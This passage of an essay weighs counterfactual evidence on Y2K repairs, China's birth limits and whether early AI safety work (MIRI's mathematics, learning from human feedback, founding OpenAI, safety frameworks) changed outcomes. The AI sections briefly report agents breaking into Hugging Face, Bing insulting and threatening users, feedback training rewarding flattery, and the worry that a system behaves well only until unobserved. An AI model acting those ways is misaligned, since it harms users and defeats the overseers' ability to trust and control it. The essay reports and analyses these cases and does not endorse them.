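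This reply covers shared software but not the programs that banks and ministries had written for themselves, which no foreign supplier could repair. Defenders say that the late starters depended less on computers, which is plausible for Russia but much less so for Italy and South Korea. A better explanation is that they worked quickly in 1999 and learned from others where to look. By then engineers had found that the chips inside most industrial equipment worked the same whatever the year, so late starters could skip much of the checking that early starters had paid for.

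Defenders also say that people quietly repaired many failures after the date. A company has no reason to announce that its invoices were wrong for a week, and the Sheffield laboratory took months to notice its mistake. Counts of failures in the first days of January are therefore too low everywhere. But quiet repair also supports Quiggin's argument, because a fault that a company can correct unnoticed was probably not worth a large sum to prevent.

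Setting a system's clock forward was a more direct way to find out what it would do if left unrepaired. When Chrysler did this at one of its assembly plants in 1997, the security system stopped letting people in or out. Such a test shows what would have happened to one system without repairs, so it needs no comparison country. If more organisations had kept unrepaired copies of their programs and run them past 1 January 2000, we would now know much more about which repairs were necessary.

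The evidence supports a narrower claim than Quiggin's, that many organisations could have saved money by starting repairs later or waiting for minor programs to fail. The evidence doesn't show that the world could have left its banking and telephone software alone, because no country went through January 2000 with both unrepaired.

### Building a China without birth limits

China's one-child policy was a response to a very long-range forecast. In 1980, Chinese scientists projected that the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 if women kept having three children each. A group led by Song Jian thought the best population for 2080 would be 700 million or fewer. But women were already having fewer than three children on average by 1979, so the 3 billion projection assumed a higher fertility rate than China actually had.

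Much of the earlier fall happened under another policy. Officials began promoting later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children in the early 1970s, and made this a national campaign in 1973. They sent staff to villages to record pregnancies, pressed couples with two children to accept contraception or sterilisation, and denied further children the registration they needed for schooling and food coupons. Anyone asking what "the policy" achieved therefore has to say whether they mean the limits of the 1970s, the one-child limit that followed, or both.

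Chinese officials say that birth control prevented 400 million births. An official study in the late 1990s arrived at 338 million by assuming that, without birth control, the birth rate would have fallen only from about 35 per thousand people in 1970 to 28 in 1998. But incomes rose quickly over that period, and people in most countries have fewer children as they grow richer. In sixteen countries that had started with similar birth rates, the average fell to 21.

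The synthetic control method replaces a hand-picked list of countries with a weighted average. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, gave each of 63 countries a weight so that the mixture resembled China before the policy in its fertility, life expectancy, income and schooling, among other things. They then followed the same mixture afterwards. The estimated effect in year $t$ is

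$$\alpha_t=F_{\text{China},t}-\sum_j w_jF_{j,t},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

where $F$ is the number of children per woman and $w_j$ is the weight on country $j$. They also applied the procedure to countries that had not adopted China's policy. If a gap as large as China's often appears there too, it could easily be due to chance.

For the 1973 campaign, the mixture was mostly India, Jordan, Thailand and Ireland, and the gap between it and China was too large to be chance. Gietel-Basten and colleagues estimate that China had 85 million fewer people by the end of the decade because of the campaign. They found no significant effect of the one-child limit. Their artificial China, which kept the 1973 rules, had 70 million fewer people in 2015 than the real China.

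Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, objects that the method is less neutral than it seems. The researchers had to leave out 123 countries for lack of data, and women in those countries had about one more child on average than women in the countries included. In the comparison for 1979, South Korea makes up three quarters of the artificial China. South Korea had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world and a family planning programme. All the main countries in the 1973 mixture except Ireland also had family planning programmes. The method therefore compares China's policy with milder policies elsewhere, which produces a smaller estimated effect than a comparison with no policy would.

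Liu, Rios-Avila and Han (2020), in *Is China’s Low Fertility Rate Caused by the Population Control Policy?*, excluded South Korea for this reason. They estimate that the two policies together prevented 164 to 268 million births from 1971 to 2016. But their artificial China was about fifteen times as rich per person as the real one before the policy began. If richer countries were closer to having small families anyway, this gap also makes the effect look smaller.

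Their conclusion that the policies did little in the long run can also mislead. They estimate that the policies reduced births by an average of 6.5 a year per thousand people from 1971 to 1979. With a population of about 900 million, that comes to roughly 50 million prevented births over the nine years, so at least 110 million of their total must fall after 1979. The effect on the yearly birth rate had almost disappeared by 2016, but the births prevented before then still count toward the total.

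### Why the estimates differ so much

The highest estimates come from the American demographer Goodkind. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) compared China with Vietnam, with India, and with the same sixteen countries that critics of the official figure had chosen. The paper provoked so much anger that some researchers wanted the journal to withdraw it (Hvistendahl, 2017, *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*).

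| Source | What it counts | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official study | Births, 1970–1998, all limits | A slow decline in China itself | 338 million |
| Liu and colleagues | Births, 1971–2016, all limits | Weighted Asian or developing countries | 164–268 million |
| Goodkind | People by 2015, all limits | Vietnam | 360 million |
| Goodkind | People by 2015, all limits | Sixteen countries | 520 million |
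| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | People by 1979, limits of the 1970s | Weighted countries, led by India | 85 million |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | People by 2015, one-child limit only | Weighted countries, mostly South Korea | No significant effect |
| Goodkind | People by 2015, one-child limit only | Sixteen countries, with a rebound in births | 400 million |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. A count of missing people includes the children that missing children would have had, so it keeps growing for decades after a policy ends. But the last two rows conflict, since both concern what the one-child limit added by 2015.

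That disagreement depends on what Chinese families would have done in the 1980s under the old rules. Goodkind thinks births would have rebounded to about four per woman. Officials had made couples wait in the 1970s, and those couples still wanted children. The government was breaking up the collective farms through which it had enforced the limits, and parents who could no longer count on the collective in old age needed children to support them. The government had also relaxed the rules on late marriage, and the average age at marriage fell by three years. If Goodkind is right, the one-child limit had a large effect even though the birth rate stayed flat in the 1980s, because it would otherwise have risen.

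Some rebound is likely, given how many couples rushed to marry. But the figure of four births per woman comes from Taiwan, where fertility fell to that level ten years after it was at China's 1970 rate. Hardly any country's fertility has recovered by more than one birth per woman. Synthetic control can't determine the size of the rebound, because no other country had held births down as China did in the 1970s and then stopped.

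Goodkind also asks how a policy that led to the sterilisation of almost a quarter of Chinese women could have made no difference to births. This is possible if most of those women would have stopped having children anyway, in which case the policy did great harm for little effect. Parents in areas of China with double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children, which suggests that the limits reduced births at least somewhat. But officials may have set higher fines in places that already differed.

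The effects of ending the policy are only weak evidence about the effects of introducing it. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* finds that neither relaxing the limits nor paying parents has raised fertility much. But by then China was far richer than in 1980, and a generation had grown up thinking of one child as normal, which may be an effect of the policy.

China's birth limits of the 1970s almost certainly reduced births by tens of millions. The evidence on the one-child limit is reasonably consistent with a reduction of anywhere from very few births to a few hundred million. Muehlhauser and Sinick had the same doubt in 2013, and it remains despite better statistics.

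### Whether the best-measured cases are the least like AI

AI Impacts did not score ozone or the one-child policy in its 2020 survey, so the ratings below are rough judgements that use the survey's scale and published weights.

| Feature | Weight | Ozone warning, 1974 | One-child limit, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Lack of feedback | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Complex prediction | 5 | 6 | 5 |
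| Novelty | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Severity | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Low scientific concern | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Specificity | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Weighted score | | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The one-child limit scores higher than ozone only because it was aimed so far into the future. Without the rating for years in advance, ozone scores 5.2 and the one-child limit 3.9, which seems a better guide to how much each resembles AI preparation. The score also depends on the date of the action. The ozone hole already existed in 1987, so the Montreal Protocol would score only 4.1 with the same ratings on everything else.

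The next table shows each case's likeness alongside how well we know what would have happened otherwise. The second column is again a judgement out of 10. The table includes Szilárd's patent for comparison.

| Case | Likeness to AI preparation | Knowledge of the alternative | Main gap in that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's patent | 7.2 | 8 | Whether it kept him interested in chain reactions |
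| One-child limit | 6.5 | 3 | Whether births would have rebounded |
| Ozone warning | 6.0 | 7 | How soon others would have acted |
| Year 2000 problem | 5.8 | 5 | How far late starters relied on others' repairs |

Four cases are too few to reveal a pattern, but there are reasons to expect that the more a case resembles AI, the harder its alternative history will be to estimate. A simulation requires knowing the laws that govern the system, and people who know those laws can usually work out whether their efforts are helping. A comparison of countries requires some that did not receive the treatment, but the most worrying AI disasters would affect every country at once. Synthetic control requires a long record from before the action, which a new technology doesn't have.

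Szilárd's patent is an exception to this pattern because it failed so completely to change British policy that we don't need a model to see it. Historians can often be confident that an action changed nothing, even in a case that closely resembles AI preparation, but they find it much harder to show that an action succeeded. A collection of well-understood cases may therefore make early action look less effective than it was.

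A case can also become measurable long after people acted in it, so researchers can now measure some cases that resemble AI preparation in how little people knew when they acted. Molina and Rowland published eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and they could not have run the 2009 simulation. This makes their case more useful than the year 2000 problem, because programmers in 1995 already understood exactly what was wrong with a two-digit date.

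Later science can't settle every part of an alternative history. In all three cases with data, the largest remaining uncertainty is what other people (manufacturers and governments, foreign programmers, or Chinese couples) would have done. Safety research done decades before a technology exists has its effect almost entirely through other people, by giving them ideas or persuading them to work on the problem. Even if we knew everything about how the technology behaved, we would still have to use documents and memories to reconstruct most of what would have happened without the research.

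## Whether early work on AI safety made a difference

People have been preparing for advanced AI for long enough that their work is now a historical case. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says he had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but decided he was completely wrong. Around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to have.

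Four kinds of early work had the best chance of changing what followed.

| Action | Prediction behind it | Aim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical research, from about 2003 | Smarter-than-human AI will come and won't be good by default | Work out the mathematics of safe AI beforehand | Published theory, with no known use in commercial models |
| Learning from human feedback, from 2015 | Developers will need to train AI on people's judgements, and simple ways of doing so may eventually fail | Get the simple method working, then improve on it | A standard way to train chatbots |
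| Founding and funding laboratories, 2010–2015 | Someone will build general AI, and one company might control it | Put it in safer hands | Several rich companies in a race |
| Field-building and policy, from about 2006 | Too few people will take the problem seriously in time | Recruit researchers and make the worry respectable | A research field and company safety rules |

### The mathematics of safe AI

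The 2013 question was about Yudkowsky's Friendly AI mathematics, which MIRI continued under the name agent foundations. MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself. In 2016 they published logical induction, a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

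In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new projects that involved much more engineering. Three years later Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was referring to the new projects, not to the 2013 mathematics. In its 2024 update, which covers both, MIRI concedes that nobody, itself included, had made much progress compared with what was needed. MIRI now gives priority to policy and public communication, and wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

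Organisations rarely call their own research a failure, so this judgement is better evidence than the same one from a rival would be. But MIRI's new strategy also relies on pessimism about research. In the discussion under the update, one defender of the strategy wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers might solve alignment in time.

Some people close to MIRI were less pessimistic. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, objected that research was still what MIRI did best in the long run. A reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it, so the failure of a few researchers is weak evidence that alignment is insoluble. That is a good reason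 to continue the research, but it doesn't show that the early work has achieved anything yet.

Without MIRI, hardly anyone would have done this mathematics. Yet today's commercial models would probably be much the same, because their developers trained large neural networks without using MIRI's theory. We can be fairly confident of this, as we can about Szilárd's patent. The work may still have had an effect through the people it interested. Paul Christiano, who wrote a paper on probability and logic with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, later led the early work on human feedback. Nobody knows whether he would have taken up alignment without MIRI.

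MIRI's forecasts have done better than its plan. In 2013 Sinick saw the MIRI team's youth and inexperience as a reason to doubt its ability to forecast AI, as he had with *The Limits to Growth* (Muehlhauser and Sinick). But many AI researchers now worry that capable systems might not behave well. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that general AI was nine years away. If that is right, the researchers of 2013 had about twenty years to prepare, not the forty or more that Muehlhauser's question allowed for. They were working on a real problem, but their solution has not so far suited the AI systems that people have built.

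### Learning from human feedback

To train a model on human feedback, developers show people pairs of its outputs and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives outputs $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer $A$ with probability

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred over the other, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. The developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make the main model produce outputs that score highly, without anyone having to write down what makes an answer good.

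Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. He expected it to run into difficulties eventually, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and because a system might behave well only until it no longer had to. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A first attempt to apply the approach to language models that year looked unpromising, and OpenAI did not finish a project of that kind until 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained partly in this way, in November 2022.

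Even without the safety researchers, someone would almost certainly have developed the method. As early as 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had taught a program to play Tetris using a trainer's approval, and companies had a strong commercial reason to make their models do what customers wanted. It is much less clear when it would have happened. A critic who argued with Christiano in 2023 said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities to have set the method up before ChatGPT. The critic overlooked DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, in September 2022. But Sparrow is weak evidence that people outside the original group would have developed the method by then, because Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language project, had moved to DeepMind and co-written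 the Sparrow paper.

To find out whether training on feedback sped up AI, we have to compare it with the next best method. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But without this method, OpenAI would probably have trained its models to imitate good answers that people had written. Imitation also improved GPT-3 in the same tests, though by less.

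Christiano thinks a version of ChatGPT trained by imitation alone would have caused about as much excitement, because ChatGPT was free and easy to use and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. His critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023 and had apparently not been trained with human feedback. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not. So we can't infer from Bing how well a careful company would have done by imitation alone.

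Christiano guessed that his own work on feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a year's total investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. The critic gave this money extra weight because more of it would go directly towards general AI, and concluded that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, with at least half of that effect due to human feedback. These are rough guesses by two people who took part in the debate from the start, but even the higher one is less than four months.

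The benefits are also smaller than Christiano hoped. Human feedback makes models more useful and easier to steer, but it rewards answers that look good to people, including flattery and confident mistakes. He concedes that most of the methods he wanted to develop next did not work on the models of the time. The methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so work on them could have waited. The early start probably gave researchers practical experience, but not much of a lead on the harder problems.

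### Laboratories founded out of fear

The main way early AI safety work may have backfired is by helping to found AI laboratories. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who worries about AI risk, invested in later rounds and ended up owning about 1 per cent of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's progress soon alarmed Elon Musk.

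*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

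These emails are good evidence of motive because Altman wrote them in private, years before he and Musk fell out. The record is incomplete, though, because the emails became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts, and both sides had an interest in which ones people read. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* adds that both men had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

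Musk's and Altman's 2026 court testimony is weaker evidence, because each wanted the jury to believe that he was the one who had stayed true to OpenAI's mission. According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders did not think any one person should control general AI. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

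The founders had other motives too. Hagey reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation had already turned Altman towards ambitious technology, including AI. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes how OpenAI's executives worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator", and how he later suggested making the company part of Tesla. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Axios that the real motive was power.

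Altman might therefore have started an AI company even if nobody had warned him about AI, but it would probably have been a different one. OpenAI took its nonprofit form because of the warnings, and much of its appeal to recruits came from them too. Altman told Musk that the mission motivated these recruits.

It is harder to say how much depended on Musk. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to another article in Fortune (2026). Altman was trying to soothe an angry former partner, so he may have exaggerated. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune (2024)), so he gave less than a third of the donations. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, a figure Musk's lawyer used in his closing argument (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle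 Over OpenAI*). But Musk's support came first, and he told his partners to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not, which must have made it easier to recruit people from Google.

Yudkowsky himself thinks that OpenAI's launch did terrible damage to humanity's chances of survival. The emails show that OpenAI was racing DeepMind from the beginning. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In January 2016, someone had warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that they could share less later, but that openness helped them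 recruit in the meantime.

By October 2022, rivalry was an explicit part of OpenAI's plans. In an email to the board, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a small model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to get funding. He doesn't say in the quoted passage that having fewer competitors would make the race safer, though it might.

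Those who defend the founders reply that someone would have built this technology anyway, and that otherwise companies with no interest in safety would have developed it. There is good evidence for the first claim. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the public. Altman's 2022 email shows that he expected "Stability or someone else" to release a similar model soon. But those competitors were following the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, so they might not have existed without it. Altman has also said that general AI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it (Fortune (2025)). That account flatters him, but if it is accurate, few people were ready to start a similar laboratory.

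Without OpenAI, Google would most plausibly have led, and the public would have first used a good chatbot perhaps one to three years later than it did, though that range is a guess. We can be fairly confident that fear of AI helped to create OpenAI in the form it took, and moderately confident that OpenAI intensified the competition. Whether the world is more dangerous as a result is much less certain, because it depends on how carefully Google would have acted without a serious rival.

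### From a fringe worry to company rules

Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI focused on building communities of people who cared about risks from AI. Later efforts were directed at scientists. Katja Grace told Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that her survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2017, was useful partly because people could cite it to show that the worry "isn't a crazy idea". Only about a fifth of those invited responded, but the paper was among the most discussed of the year. Work on regulation sometimes had to wait. In June 2015, Altman and Musk were preparing an open letter on regulating AI, and Altman suggested holding it back until their laboratory was under way.

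Concern spread quickly in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI writes that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year, and gives much of the credit to the release of ChatGPT and to public statements by Hinton and Bengio. Hinton has said that the abilities of recent models changed his mind. Much of the alarm would therefore probably have come without two decades of advocacy, though the advocates had arguments and experts ready when politicians began to ask. The charge that safety researchers sped up AI is also harder to assess, because ChatGPT both intensified the race and made governments pay attention.

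The early work more clearly influenced the form of companies' safety rules. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. In September 2023 its evaluations team, which later became METR, proposed that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and stop if they could not provide them. Anthropic published the first such policy that month, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Without this group, companies would probably still have adopted safety rules after ChatGPT, but the rules might have dealt mainly with privacy, bias and offensive answers. We can be fairly confident of this influence because the people and dates are well documented.

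Their effect on behaviour is less certain. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A critic can fairly say that a company will keep such a promise only until keeping it hurts the business.

The best evidence on the other side comes from that August. According to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of capability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The early safety researchers came up with the idea of fixing such levels in advance. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so the company also had legal and commercial reasons to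 pause. The same reasons applied to the two-week training pause it announced later in August. To separate the influence of the early research from that of the attack, a historian would need OpenAI's internal records of why it stopped each piece of work and whether anyone had proposed doing so before the attack.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for developers to slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that both men agreed with him. Amodei had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017, and had persuaded him to test his method with real human feedback instead of a simulation. Some of the people who had done most to build the technology were therefore calling for restraint. Early advocates can count this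 as a success, and their critics can reply that the appeal would have been less urgent if these men had not founded competing companies.

### Judging a case that is still going on

Historians of the ozone layer know that the worst did not happen, but nobody yet knows how the development of AI will end. Hindsight bias may later lead people to see the founding of OpenAI as either an obvious mistake or an act of foresight. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by judging short-term effects, such as whether a safety framework delayed a release, and recording those judgements before they know the outcome.

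Most of the witnesses took part in the events they describe, so developers with no connection to the safety movement would be better sources on some questions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, the people at Google who decided not to release a chatbot in 2021 could say how long they would have waited if ChatGPT had not been released.

A further difficulty is that the same few people both predicted general AI and built it. When a forecaster goes on to found a laboratory, a correct forecast is no longer independent evidence of skill at forecasting. The forecaster's action may also have made the danger more likely. Let $p_0$ be the chance that dangerous AI arrives within some period if nobody gives an early warning, $p_1$ the chance if people do, and $s$ the share of the expected loss that the resulting safety work averts. The expected loss falls only if $p_1(1-s)<p_0$, which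 means

$$s>1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose that dangerous AI would otherwise have been equally likely to arrive at any time in a forty-year period, with a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first twenty years. Bringing every possible date forward by four weeks raises that chance to about 50.2 per cent, and safety work has to avert only about 0.4 per cent of the loss to compensate. Bringing the dates forward by two years raises the chance to 55 per cent, and the work has to avert about 9 per cent. Christiano's guess for the effect of ChatGPT is close to four weeks, and a pessimistic guess for the effect of founding OpenAI is close to two years. Someone who believes the two-year guess needs much stronger evidence that the safety work is effective before concluding that the early warnings did more good than harm.
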